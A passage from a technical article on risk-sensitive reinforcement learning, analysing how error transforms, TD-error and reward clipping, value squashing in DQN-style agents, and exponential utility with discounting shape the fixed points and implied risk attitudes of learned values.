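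The theorem then guarantees that the estimates converge to the right limit, but almost nothing about how fast. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, errors can range from −200 to 200. At θ = 0.1, the steepest slope in that range is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, times the flattest. Real errors are usually much smaller than the bound, but large ones can still disrupt learning. Suppose an agent with θ = 1 and η = 0.1 values the running gamble at 9, and then loses. The exponential transform turns the error of −9 into about −8,100, so the estimate falls from 9 to about −800. The transform of a positive error is at most 1, so the estimate rises by at most 0.1 per update and takes at least 8,000 updates to recover. A step size below 1/8,100 would limit the fall to about 1, but the estimate could then rise by less than 1/8,100 per update. This is one reason practitioners clip large errors.

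Power functions cause trouble both near zero and at large errors. For the trouble near zero, Shen and colleagues suggest either replacing the curve there with a straight line or shifting it slightly to remove its steepest or flattest point. A straight line on both sides of zero changes the learned value of a gamble only if some outcome is close enough to that value for the error to fall on the line. The shift usually changes the value slightly.

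Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer people's attitudes to risk from their choices, and for this they needed a learning rule that converges with curves like those of prospect theory. They drop the requirement of a minimum slope everywhere and ask for a maximum slope only within any bounded range. In place of the old conditions, they look for a bound K on the Q-values such that

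max(|u(M)|, |u(−M)|) / (1 − γ) < K × (smallest slope of u between −M − K and M + K)

where M is the largest possible reward. If such a K exists, the update is a contraction among tables whose values stay below K in size, and an update that starts inside this region can't leave it. The region therefore contains exactly one fixed point.

For Ratliff and Mazumdar's version of the prospect-theory curve, which uses the small shift near zero, a suitable K exists for every choice of parameters. For exponential transforms, their proof works only when θ is small. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, their formula allows θ up to about 0.0037. At that θ, an agent would value an even chance of 0 or 100, the whole range of possible returns, at 45.4, so the permitted risk aversion is mild. The limit comes from the proof, since truncation works for every θ. Ratliff and Mazumdar also report that the step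 size limit of 1/L was stricter than necessary in their computations. They increased the step size until successive tables began to move apart, then reduced it.

Without discounting, the contraction argument fails because the factor 1 − ηε(1−γ) equals 1 when γ = 1. Su and colleagues study this case for the exponential transform, in problems where every policy eventually reaches an end state. Even then, the entropic value can be minus infinity. Suppose each step costs 1 and the episode ends after each step with probability 1/2. The expected total cost is 2, but each further step is half as likely as the one before and multiplies exp(θ × total cost) by e^θ. The entropic value is −3.09 at θ = 0.5 and −8.35 at θ = 0.69, and it is minus infinity once θ reaches log 2, about 0.693. Su and colleagues use a different argument to prove convergence when the TD errors stay within limits chosen in advance.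 If an error leaves those limits, their algorithm stops and returns minus infinity as the value.

### A rule built for Gaussian targets

*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* proposes a transform that avoids exploding errors. Its update is

V(s) ← V(s) + 2ησ(βδ)δ

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse and corresponds to θ = −β. At β = 0, the sigmoid equals 1/2 and the rule is ordinary TD learning.

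For a risk-averse agent, the rule is equivalent to the κ rule with κ = tanh(θ|δ|/2), so κ grows with the size of the surprise. With β = −1, κ is 0.05 for a surprise of 0.1 and 0.99 for a surprise of 5. Small good and bad surprises therefore count almost equally, while large bad surprises count nearly double and large good ones hardly at all. Because the transform at most doubles a bad surprise, an error of −9 becomes about −18, compared with about −8,100 under the exponential transform.

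If the target has a Gaussian distribution, the estimate settles exactly at the entropic value. The proof pairs each good surprise δ with the equally large bad surprise −δ. Let the target have mean μ and variance s². The sigmoid gives the good surprise exp(βδ) times the weight of the bad one. The Gaussian density makes the good surprise exp(−2δ(v − μ)/s²) times as likely as the bad one. The two factors cancel when

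v = μ + βs²/2

This doesn't depend on δ, so at this v every pair balances separately. The estimate rises when v is lower, because the good surprise then outweighs the bad one in every pair, and falls when v is higher. The balance point is therefore unique and stable. It equals the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, which is the exact entropic value for a Gaussian.

This result concerns the average update. The paper notes that convergence with individual samples requires a stronger result, which would follow from a conjecture it proposes.

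The pairing argument depends on the shape of the Gaussian, so the paper also tests a uniform distribution. The test drew 4,000 samples from either a standard Gaussian or a uniform distribution between −2 and 2, used five values of β from −4 to 4, and repeated each estimate ten times. For Gaussian samples, the estimates stabilized around the true entropic values. For uniform samples, they settled away from the true values unless β was 0, although a higher β still gave a higher estimate. At β = −4, for example, the balance point for uniform samples is −1.62, while the true entropic value is −1.31.

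The paper suggests that the central limit theorem may make targets approximately Gaussian in practice. That theorem concerns sums of many random quantities, such as returns, but a TD target contains only one reward and one estimated next value. In a problem with fixed rewards and two possible next states, the target can take only two values, however long the episode is.

The exponential error transform is a model-free rule for estimating entropic values under general unknown distributions, although the paper states that no such rule exists. The sigmoid rule protects against huge updates, but it is exact only for Gaussian targets.

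### When a larger prize lowers the value

A more serious problem is that the sigmoid transform does not always increase with the error. For a risk-averse agent, its output rises with the size of a good surprise only until βδ reaches about −1.28, then falls towards zero. With β = −1, a good surprise of 1.28 raises the estimate by 0.56η, but one of 10 raises it by only 0.0009η. The exponential transform also levels off for good surprises, but it never decreases.

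So improving a gamble can make the agent value it less. At β = −1, the rule gives an even chance of 2 or nothing a value of 0.44. If the prize increases from 2 to 10, that value drops to about 0.001, while the true entropic value rises from 0.57 to 0.69.

| Gamble | θ (= −β) | Entropic value, learned by the exponential transform | Value learned by the sigmoid rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 0, equally likely | 0.1 | 3.52 | 3.46 |
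| 2 or 0, equally likely | 1 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 10 or 0, equally likely | 1 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 10 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0 | 1 | 4.60 | 0.09 or 9.78 |

The sigmoid rule is a good approximation when θ times the typical surprise is small, as in the top row. For larger surprises, the argument that linked the learned values to an objective fails because it requires monotone valuations. Without monotonicity, a greedy choice in a later state can lower the value of an earlier state, and the policy is not guaranteed to maximize any nested objective.

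### Two answers for the same gamble

The bottom row of the table shows that the sigmoid rule need not have a unique answer. The gamble pays 10 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, and β = −1. The estimate v stops moving on average when

0.99 × (10 − v) / (1 + exp(10 − v)) = 0.01 × v / (1 + exp(−v))

The left side is the upward push from wins and the right side is the downward push from losses, each divided by 2η. Three values of v satisfy the equation:

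- At 0.09, both sides are about 0.0005. A win is a surprise of almost 10, which is far beyond the turning point, so it hardly moves the estimate.
- At 5.69, both sides are about 0.057. Just above this value the upward push is stronger, and just below it the downward push is stronger, so the estimate moves away in either direction.
- At 9.78, both sides are about 0.098. A win is now a small surprise, which the transform leaves almost at full strength.

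If the steps are small, the estimate therefore ends up near 0.09 when it starts below 5.69 and near 9.78 when it starts above. The entropic value of 4.60 is not a solution. An agent whose estimates start at zero, a common default, learns to value a 99% chance of 10 at less than a sure 0.1. An agent that starts with an estimate of 10 learns a value close to the mean of 9.9.

Both agents can make the wrong choice by the entropic standard. An agent with true entropic preferences would gamble rather than take a sure 4, but the agent that started at zero takes the 4. The entropic agent would take a sure 5 rather than gamble, but the agent that started at 10 gambles. The two agents have the same risk parameter and can have the same experience. They differ only in their starting point, which designers normally regard as harmless.

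With larger steps, the outcome depends on the order in which the samples arrive as well as on the starting estimate. With a constant η of 0.1, three losses in a row move the estimate from 9.78 to 5.01, across the dividing line. If the estimate then falls to 0.09, returning to the line would take about 11,000 consecutive wins, which practically never happens at a loss rate of 1%.

The paper's estimation test could not have revealed this problem because, with uniform samples, the balance condition has only one solution within the range of the data for any β. The paper notes that a badly chosen starting estimate can make learning very slow, because most samples may fall where the sigmoid is close to zero. To prevent this, it replaces σ with c + (1 − 2c)σ, where c is small and positive, so that no surprise gets a weight close to zero. The paper reports that this worked well for β close to 0,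 especially when used only for the first few updates.

Using a larger c throughout would also restore uniqueness, because the transform becomes increasing once c exceeds about 0.083, and the theorem of Shen and colleagues then applies. But the result is no longer the entropic value, even for Gaussian targets. With c = 0.1, the gamble with a 99% chance of 10 has a single value, 9.81, and the agent is much less risk-averse than intended with β = −1.

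### Several minima in practice

If an update follows the slope of a loss function, its transform is increasing exactly when the loss is convex. The sigmoid rule's two stable values are therefore two minima of a non-convex loss. Udovichenko and colleagues compared this loss with the convex one behind the exponential transform by training neural networks on simulated stock trading. They also included an older loss, the squared difference between exp(−θV) and exp(−θ × target). This loss has the correct minimum, but its gradients shrink or explode with the level of V, so adding a constant to the rewards changes how well the network learns.

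When the returns were Gaussian, all three losses performed about equally well. When a quadratic final payment made the returns non-Gaussian, the sigmoid loss produced the wrong values, as the theory predicts. In a third task, the agent had to hedge an option, a contract whose payoff depends on the final stock price. With θ = 10, all five runs with the older loss failed, while the runs with the other two losses converged. At high risk aversion, results varied more between runs with the sigmoid loss than with the exponential transform. Udovichenko and colleagues suspect that some runs got stuck in a local minimum, but they didn't check this directly.

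The two losses did equally well in a simulated warehouse, where an agent received a reward of 15 for each delivered item and a penalty of 1 for each move. The risk parameter was only 0.1, which puts the turning point of the sigmoid transform at an error of 12.8, and few errors in such a task are likely to be that large.

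## Do clipping and rescaling, added for stability, change the objective?

Designers use the transforms above to change an agent's attitude to risk. Engineers also apply similar functions to keep training stable, because rewards that are large or vary widely in size can destabilize a neural network. These functions still move the fixed point, so they can unintentionally make an agent risk-averse or risk-seeking.

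### Clipping the TD error

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained the deep Q-network, or DQN, to play Atari video games. DQN uses a neural network instead of a table of Q-values and trains it with the Huber loss of the TD error. This loss is quadratic for errors between −1 and 1 and linear outside that range. Its slope is the TD error clipped to between −1 and 1, so the loss acts as an error transform.

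*Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) explains the appeal with an agent that walks along a cliff. The agent must learn that stepping off is worse than continuing along the cliff, but it doesn't need to know exactly how much worse. A squared error makes the network use much of its limited capacity to fit that exact figure.

The exact figure does matter when the bad outcome happens by chance. Suppose an action leads to a loss of 100 with probability 0.01 and to nothing otherwise. Its mean is −1. With clipping, a loss pushes the estimate v down by 1 and every other outcome pushes it up by |v|, so it settles where

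0.99 × |v| = 0.01 × 1

This gives v = −0.0101, about a hundredth of the true expected loss. The clipping threshold would have to be 99 instead of 1 for the estimate to reach −1. The agent is therefore risk-seeking about rare large losses, and would take this risk rather than accept a sure loss of 0.02. Clipping shrinks rare gains in the same way, so the agent values a 1% chance of winning 100 at only 0.0101, which makes it risk-averse about rare large gains.

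Because the clipped error is flat beyond ±1, it also fails the minimum-slope condition for error transforms. In the running example, a gamble with equal chances of 9 and 0, any estimate from 1 to 8 gives clipped errors of +1 and −1, which cancel on average. Every estimate in that range is a fixed point, so whether the agent prefers the safe 4 depends on its starting estimate and the order of its samples. The estimate settles at 8.04 if the chance of winning is 51% and at 0.96 if it is 49%, although the mean differs only slightly, at 4.59 and 4.41.

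The learned value thus behaves like a median when the stakes are large and equals the mean when they are small, so the agent's attitude to risk depends on the units of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten changes the gamble to one between 0.9 and 0. No error then reaches the clipping threshold at the solution, and the estimate settles at the mean of 0.45.

Patterson and colleagues call the fixed point of DQN's update an open question. If the values are stored in a table and every gamble has a unique balance point, the earlier argument about exact updates still applies, and the agent maximizes a nested version of this compromise between mean and median. The argument does not cover the added difficulties of using a neural network.

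Patterson and colleagues propose a loss that keeps the stability without the bias. DQN applies the Huber function to each TD error and then averages the results, while their loss averages the TD errors in each state first and applies the Huber function to that average. In the example, the average error is zero at v = −1, so the loss is smallest at the true mean. The Huber function now limits how much one badly predicted state can dominate the others, but it no longer reduces the influence of rare outcomes within a state.

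The resulting optimization problem is harder, because an unbiased gradient estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting state. Their algorithm avoids the need for two samples by learning a second function that estimates the average TD error. In their experiments, it outperformed deep agents that clip TD errors, and it did so without a target network, the delayed copy of the value network that DQN uses to compute its targets.

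### Clipping the reward

DQN also clips each reward to the range from −1 to 1. This is a reward transform, so the agent maximizes the expected discounted sum of the clipped rewards. A 1% chance of losing 100 becomes a 1% chance of losing 1, with a mean of −0.01. Error clipping gives almost the same value, but reward clipping also changes the value of sure outcomes. In the running example, the safe reward of 4 becomes 1 and the gamble's value becomes 0.45.

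*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a bowling game of one throw. If the reward is the number of pins that fall, then under clipping any policy that always knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

Pohlen and colleagues also note that most Atari researchers end a training episode when the player loses a life. They say this makes the agent risk-averse, because a lost life then has a continuation value of zero. The agent still maximizes an expected return, but in a harsher version of the game than the one researchers use to score it.

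### Squashing the values

Pohlen and colleagues wanted to keep the original rewards, so they compressed the values instead. Their function is

h(z) = sign(z) (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

with ε = 0.01. The network predicts a squashed value Q. To build a target, the agent undoes the squashing, adds the reward and squashes the result again:

h(r + γ maxₐ′ h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

In a deterministic environment, this leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Let Q* be the ordinary optimal values. Putting h(Q*) into the target gives h(r + γ max Q*), which equals h(Q*), so the squashed values h(Q*) are the fixed point. Since h is increasing, the best action in each state stays the same.

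In a random environment, the agent averages targets squashed by a function h, and the average of h(X) generally differs from h of the average. Decoding with h⁻¹ then gives a gamble X the learned value h⁻¹(E h(X)), which is the classical certainty equivalent with h as the utility function.

A 50/50 gamble between 0 and 99 has a mean of 49.5, but the agent values it at 31.3, because it averages the squashed outcomes, 0 and 9.99, and decodes the result, 4.995. It values a 50/50 gamble between 0 and −99 at −31.3 instead of −49.5. The agent is therefore risk-averse over gains, where h is concave, and risk-seeking over losses, where h is convex. Kahneman and Tversky described a similar pattern in people, but here it comes from h, a function meant to help a network fit large numbers.

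The effect weakens far from zero, as it does with the square-root utility. Adding a guaranteed 1,000 to the gamble between 0 and 99 gives a learned value of 1,049.1, close to the mean of 1,049.5.

Pohlen and colleagues trained on squashed targets with the Huber loss, which brings back the problem of flat regions. For the gamble between 0 and 99, any squashed estimate from 1 to 8.99 balances the clipped errors. These correspond to decoded values from 2.9 to 83, so the figure of 31.3 applies only when training uses a squared error. The following values are for learning with a table:

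| Rule | Value of 9 or 0, equally likely | Choice against a sure 4 | Value of a 1% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD | 4.5 | gamble | −1 |
| TD error clipped at ±1 | any value from 1 to 8 | depends on start and samples | −0.01 |
| Rewards clipped at ±1 | 0.45 (the sure 4 counts as 1) | safe | −0.01 |
| Values squashed by h, squared error | 3.38 | safe | −0.21 |
| Values squashed by h, Huber loss | any value from 2.9 to 3.9 | safe | −0.02 |

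### Does the squashed update converge?

For random environments, Pohlen and colleagues prove that the squashed update is a contraction if γ is below 1/(L₁L₂), where L₁ is the steepest slope of h and L₂ is the steepest slope of its inverse. The slope of h is 1/(2√(|z| + 1)) + ε, which falls from 0.51 at zero towards 0.01 for large |z|, so the inverse has a slope of up to 100. The condition is therefore γ < 1/51, or about 0.02. The agent used γ = 0.999, which Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge is above the limit. They leave the question to later work.

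The condition is a worst case, because it combines the slope of h at zero with the slope of its inverse at infinity. A local calculation gives a more precise picture. Let c be the decoded value of a gamble X, so that h(c) = E h(X). If the decoded values of all next states rise by a small amount d, each outcome rises by γd, and E h(X) rises by γ E[h′(X)] d. Dividing by h′(c) converts this back into decoded units, so the value rises by d times

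γ E[h′(X)] / h′(c)

In ordinary TD learning, h is a straight line and this slope is γ. With the squashing function, the slope can be much larger. For the gamble between 0 and 99, the average of h′ over the two outcomes is 0.285, while h′ at 31.3 is only 0.098. With γ = 0.999, the slope is 0.999 × 0.285 / 0.098 ≈ 2.9, so a small increase in the value of every next state raises the present value by almost three times as much.

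If the slope is above 1, the update can magnify differences between two sets of decoded values, so the usual proof of uniqueness fails. There may still be only one fixed point. For example, if the episode always ends after this gamble, the agent can work backwards from the final rewards, and only one set of values is consistent with them. Multiple fixed points require a loop, in which a state's value depends on itself.

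In one example, a single state always leads back to itself and gives a reward of −30 or +70 with equal probability at each step. With γ = 0.999, the expected return is 20,000. With Pohlen and colleagues' h and a squared error, three decoded values satisfy the fixed-point equation: about 11.4, 28.9 and 19,992. The first and third are stable. At 28.9, the slope of the expected target with respect to the estimate is about 2, so the average update moves the estimate away from that value.

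At the lowest fixed point, the two targets are about −18.6 and 81.4. Their mean is 31.4, but their certainty equivalent is 11.4, because the deduction for risk cancels the whole average reward of 20 per step. If an agent's estimate starts at zero and its learning steps are small enough, the estimate therefore stays near 11.4. Given a single choice between entering this state and receiving a sure 1 per step forever, the agent would take the sure 1, which it correctly values at 1,000. An estimate that starts above 28.9 climbs to within 0.05% of the true expected return. With larger steps, a run of high rewards can also carry an estimate that started at zero past 28.9, after which it tends to keep climbing.

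### Which agents use it?

The transform came into wider use because it improved performance. Pohlen and colleagues tested their agent on 42 Atari games, and the larger version beat an average human on 40. When they removed the transform in a test on six games, learning stayed stable but performance was significantly worse.

Several well-known successors kept the function:

- R2D2, a DQN successor with a memory, used it, and MuZero took it over from R2D2. MuZero learns a model of its environment and plans with it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes the transform for MuZero's Atari version, with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.997, and applies it to predicted rewards as well as values.
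- Agent57, the first deep reinforcement learning agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, used it too, according to *Agent57* (2020).
- Muesli, another agent that learns a model, also used it, as *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) describes.

A smaller ε makes the bias slightly larger. With ε = 0.001, the gamble between 0 and 99 is worth 29.5 instead of 31.3, and the contraction condition tightens to γ < 0.002.

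This bias is hard to see in Atari games because the simulator is deterministic. Researchers add some variety, for instance by making the agent wait a random number of steps at the start of a game, but the consequences of an action are otherwise fixed. High scores on these games are therefore weak evidence of how the same agents would behave where chance matters more.

Later descriptions of the method do not always keep the restriction to deterministic environments. *Lucid Dreaming for Experience Replay* (2020) credits Pohlen and colleagues with a proof that the transform still allows an agent to learn an optimal policy, without mentioning the condition. The appendix to the Agent57 paper writes the update with the expectation inside h:

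h(r + γ E h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

This version has no bias. It is the ordinary Bellman update in different units, and it converges for the same reason. But an agent that sees one next state at a time can't compute the inner expectation. If it squashes each sampled target and then averages, it learns the biased value.

### Do recent methods avoid the bias?

At least one prominent method still uses h. Disco103, a learning rule that Oh and colleagues found through an automated search in 2025, achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined the rule and found the same h, with ε = 0.001.

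Like MuZero, Disco103 uses a network that assigns probabilities to 601 points between −300 and 300 on the squashed scale. Training splits each target between the two nearest points so that their weighted average equals the target. To read out a value, the agent averages the points, weighted by their probabilities, and then applies h⁻¹. Luo shows that this recovers a single target exactly. With several possible targets, the result is again h⁻¹(E h(X)).

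Luo also replaced h with a straight line and tested both versions on Catch, a simple game in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. The linear version scored 0.999 and the original 0.997, out of a maximum of 1. Squashing therefore wasn't needed to play Catch well, but this result doesn't show whether it would help on Atari, where rewards are more varied.

A network of this kind could avoid most of the bias by decoding each point before averaging. For the gamble between 0 and 99, it learns a probability of 0.5 for the point 0, about 0.45 for the point 9 and about 0.05 for the point 10. The points 9 and 10 decode to 97.1 and 117.4, so the probability-weighted average of the decoded points is close to 49.5, the correct mean. The small error comes from splitting targets between neighbouring points.

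The same problem occurs in ordinary regression. *PIT-SUN* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, notes that minimizing squared error on a transformed target yields the mean of the transformed target, and that applying the inverse transform to this mean doesn't generally give the original mean. *TranSUN* (2025) calls this effect retransformation bias, and both papers propose corrections. Neither paper concerns TD learning, where an uncorrected bias would also enter the targets for earlier states.

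Linear rescaling avoids the problem because multiplying all values by a positive constant leaves their order unchanged. PopArt, which adaptively rescales targets to a mean of zero and a variance of one, did significantly worse than squashing in Pohlen and colleagues' agent. They suggest that high-reward examples early in training may have disrupted the network before PopArt had adjusted to them. But in Luo's tests on Catch with all rewards multiplied by 1,000, PopArt raised the score of A2C, a standard agent, from 0.002 to 0.996.

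### Discounting large values more steeply

Squashing with h leaves sure outcomes intact because the agent undoes it. Van Hasselt and colleagues also study updates that distort the next state's value without undoing the distortion:

V(s) = E(r + g(V(s′)))

By their slope condition, this update is a contraction if the steepest slope of g is below 1. The rule (v + 1)^γ − 1 from the first section, which they call power discounting, meets the condition because its slope is steepest at zero, where it equals γ, so the learned values are always unique.

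Even a unique answer can reflect an unintended attitude to risk, as in the earlier choice between a sure next value of 1 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of 200. Van Hasselt and colleagues also vary the chance of winning while keeping the gamble's mean at 2. With γ = 0.5, the agent prefers the sure value once that chance falls below about 0.15. In the running example with γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth 3.83, down from 4.5 under linear discounting, so the agent takes the safe 4. Part of this drop occurs even without risk, because power discounting reduces a sure next value of 5 from 4.5 to 4.02, and the remaining 0.19 comes from risk aversion.

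Another of their transforms has the opposite effect. Many studies find that people discount delayed rewards roughly in proportion to 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k is a constant. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that an agent with ordinary discounting can reproduce this ranking of delayed rewards if each episode has a single reward R, at its end, and the agent replaces it by

g(R) = r exp(η(R/r − 1)), with η = −log(γ)/k

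where r is a reference reward. This function is convex, so the agent becomes risk-seeking about the size of the reward. With γ = 0.9, k = 0.1 and r = 1, it values an immediate fair gamble between 1 and 3 as much as a sure 2.45. The designer wanted a particular attitude to delay and also got a taste for gambling. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that the transform's predictions differ from those of other models when rewards are random.

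They defend nonlinear updates as possible proxies. Researchers routinely train agents with discounting even when they care about the undiscounted score, because the discounted problem is easier to learn. A squashed or nonlinearly discounted objective could be justified in the same way, but only with evidence that it leads to good policies in the intended environment. Results from deterministic games can't provide that evidence for an environment with serious risks.

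### When the starting point decides

If g is too steep, even the guarantee of a unique answer disappears. Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, study an agent that deliberately distorts future value in the way prospect theory suggests. It learns from the target

r + γ u(Q(s′, a′))

where u is an S-shaped curve that lowers small values and raises large ones. If the slope of u is below 1/γ everywhere, the update is a contraction and has one equilibrium. If the slope exceeds 1/γ in the middle of the curve, there may be several.

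Suppose a single state always gives a reward of 2 and leads back to itself, with γ = 0.8, so its true value is 10. Let u be almost 0 for values below 5 and almost 10 for values above 6, with a steep rise in between. The target for an estimate V is 2 + 0.8 × u(V), which is about 2 when V is 2 and about 10 when V is 10, so learning can settle at either value. An agent that starts with a low estimate will stay near 2 and never learn the true value, even though nothing in this environment is random.

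Borkar and Chandak prove that the average update approaches some equilibrium from almost every starting point. Their proof assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other under every policy, and it adds a little noise to the agent's perception of future value. There is always a highest and a lowest equilibrium. An agent that starts above the highest can't fall below it, and one that starts below the lowest can't rise above it.

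In simulations with 2 to 100 states, learning almost always ended at the highest or the lowest equilibrium. Borkar and Chandak then built a system with four stable equilibria, using four states, two actions and rewards close to 2. The agent reached the two middle equilibria only when it started near them. In a variant that distorts the immediate reward along with the future value, the high equilibria were higher and the low ones lower.

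Applying an S-shaped curve to the TD error instead would give a unique answer if the curve meets the slope conditions for error transforms. Borkar and Chandak did not use that version because it departs from the form of the original Q-learning update, in which each new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the target.

An agent may also show the risk attitudes of prospect theory without distortion in its learning rule. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) trained an ordinary Q-learner in environments where entering a catastrophic state ends the episode. The learned values formed an S-shaped curve, with a safe zone and a "hail Mary" region. Their correlation with the exact optimal values was 0.98 in a growing environment and 1.00 in a declining one. The agent was maximizing its expected return, and its changing attitude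 to risk was the best response to the threat of catastrophe.

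## Does learning with exponential utility optimize the exponential utility of the return?

With the exponential error transform, learning converges to values that each equal the entropic risk of their target, and the greedy policy maximizes the nested entropic risk. A designer who picks this transform may instead want an agent that maximizes the expected exponential utility of its whole return. The two goals are the same without discounting but generally differ with it, though a 2026 paper on the subject treats them as equal.

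### Why exponential utility suits step-by-step learning

The exponential of a sum is a product. Let G′ be the return from the next state s′ on. Without discounting, the return from the present state is r + G′, and

exp(−θ(r + G′)) = exp(−θr) × exp(−θG′)

Averaging the second factor over everything that can happen after s′ gives exp(−θV(s′)), where V(s′) is the entropic risk of the return from s′. The entropic risk of the whole return therefore satisfies

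V(s) = −(1/θ) log E exp(−θ(r + V(s′)))

This is the fixed-point equation of the exponential error transform with γ = 1. As with the mean, the agent needs only one number for each next state. In 1972, Ronald Howard and James Matheson used this property to develop the theory of decision processes with exponential utility.

Suppose an agent with θ = 0.1 faces two independent coin tosses in a row, each with a reward of 9 or 0. Each toss has an entropic value of 3.52. The total reward is 0, 9 or 18, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its entropic value is 7.04, which equals the sum of the entropic values of the two tosses.

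The match is useful only if the values are finite, and an earlier example showed that they can fall to minus infinity when an episode may last too long. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) establishes necessary and sufficient conditions for the undiscounted exponential update to be a contraction. It also proves that some stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step, is optimal.

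### Which other measures of the return would work?

Marthe and colleagues asked which measures of the return an agent can maximize exactly by working backwards from the last step. Their setting has a fixed number of steps and no discounting. In each state at the last step, the agent picks the action whose return distribution scores highest on the measure. It then uses those distributions to choose actions one step earlier, and so on back to the first step. A measure is "Bellman optimizable" if this procedure achieves the best possible score from every state at every step, in every decision process.

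The theorem covers continuous measures, meaning those whose score changes only slightly when the outcomes move by a small average distance. The only continuous measures that are Bellman optimizable are the mean and exponential utilities. Measures that rank all return distributions the same way, such as entropic risk and expected exponential utility, count as one. Because the theorem already allows the procedure to keep complete return distributions, storing more information about the future can't make any other continuous measure Bellman optimizable.

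The proof has two requirements. First, the best choice must not depend on reward the agent has already earned, because the procedure does not use that information. Square-root utility does not meet this requirement, since an agent with that utility becomes less averse to the same coin toss as it gets richer.

Second, the best choice in one state must not depend on what would have happened in another. The median does not meet this condition. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of receiving 20, and otherwise reaches a state where it chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble with a 40% chance of 10 and a 60% chance of 0. In that state, the sure 4 has the higher median, 4 against 0, so an agent that works backwards chooses it. But from the start, planning to take the sure 4 gives an overall median of only 4, while planning to gamble gives 10.

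The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that a continuous measure that meets the second requirement must rank gambles by the expected value of some utility function. The first requirement then leaves only linear and exponential utilities.

The theorem explains why the κ rule optimizes a nested expectile. No backward procedure of this kind can optimize the expectile of the whole return in every decision process, because that expectile is continuous and ranks gambles differently from any exponential utility. An agent can avoid this limit by adding the reward earned so far to its state, but Marthe and colleagues note that this requires much more computation.

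Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) reach the same conclusion about classical certainty equivalents in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*. They require that averaging over two stages gives the same result as averaging over both at once, and that a known reward can be taken out of the average. Every certainty equivalent of the form u⁻¹(E u(X)) meets the first condition, but only the exponential family meets the second. In their framework, the state of a discounted problem must include the running discount γᵗ.

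### What discounting changes

With discounting, the return is r + γG′, so the second factor becomes exp(−θγG′). Averaging it gives the entropic risk of G′ at the parameter θγ instead of θ. If V(s, θ) is the entropic risk of the whole return from s at parameter θ, then

V(s, θ) = −(1/θ) log E exp(−θ(r + γV(s′, θγ)))

The value at risk aversion θ depends on the next state's value at θγ, which depends on values at θγ², so the agent makes a decision t steps ahead with risk aversion θγᵗ. Kun-Jen Chung and Matthew Sobel analysed this recursion in 1987. Neuneier and Mihatsch noted that risk aversion fades because discounting shrinks the later stakes.

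The exponential error transform uses V(s′, θ) on the right-hand side, with the same θ as on the left. Evan Porteus studied this stationary form in 1975. It has one value per state and always has an optimal stationary policy, but the value is not the entropic risk of the discounted return.

Suppose the second coin toss in the earlier example comes one step after the first, with γ = 0.9. After discounting, it pays 8.1 or 0, which has an entropic value of 3.25. The stationary recursion instead computes the toss's entropic value first and then discounts it, which gives 0.9 × 3.52 = 3.17. Adding the first toss's 3.52 gives 6.77 for the whole return and 6.69 for the recursion.

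That gap is small, but it can grow over many steps. Consider an endless task in which each reward has independent Gaussian noise with variance s². For the whole return, the deduction for risk is θ/2 times the variance of the discounted sum, which is

θs² / (2(1 − γ²))

The stationary recursion deducts θs²/2 at every step and discounts the deductions as if they were rewards, so its total is

θs² / (2(1 − γ))

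The second deduction is 1 + γ times as large as the first, so with γ = 0.99 the recursion penalizes noise almost twice as much as exponential utility does.

This also qualifies a remark by Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*. They derive the stationary recursion for a discounted problem, state that it holds only approximately, and expect the approximation to be good when γ is close to 1. It is good there if the number of steps is fixed. In an endless task, however, moving γ closer to 1 also makes more steps matter, and in the Gaussian example the ratio of the two deductions moves further from 1.

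### Policies that change with time

Because risk aversion fades as θγᵗ, the policy that maximizes the exponential utility of the discounted return may act differently in the same state at different times. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows how much the policy can change over time, although the example serves another purpose there.

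In the example, an agent can play safe or take a risk. Playing safe gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Taking the risk gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of trapping the agent forever in a bad state that gives −10 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the bad state has a value of −100. A risk-neutral agent values the risky action at 0.917 and the safe one at 0.826, so it takes the risk. Thoppe and colleagues then apply the stationary recursion with a parameter of 0.1 on the next state's value, which corresponds to θ = 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111 on the target. This gives the risky action a value of −47.6 and the safe one a value of 0, so the agent plays safe forever.

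Optimizing the exponential utility of the whole return gives a different policy. The agent plays safe for 38 steps, by which time its effective θ has fallen from 0.111 to about 0.002. From then on it takes the risk at every step and eventually ends up in the bad state. Discounting shrinks the loss from the bad state so much that the small rewards before it outweigh it. Switching raises the entropic value at the start by only about 0.009. But a designer who chose exponential utility to keep the agent out of the bad state would get an agent that only takes longer to enter it.

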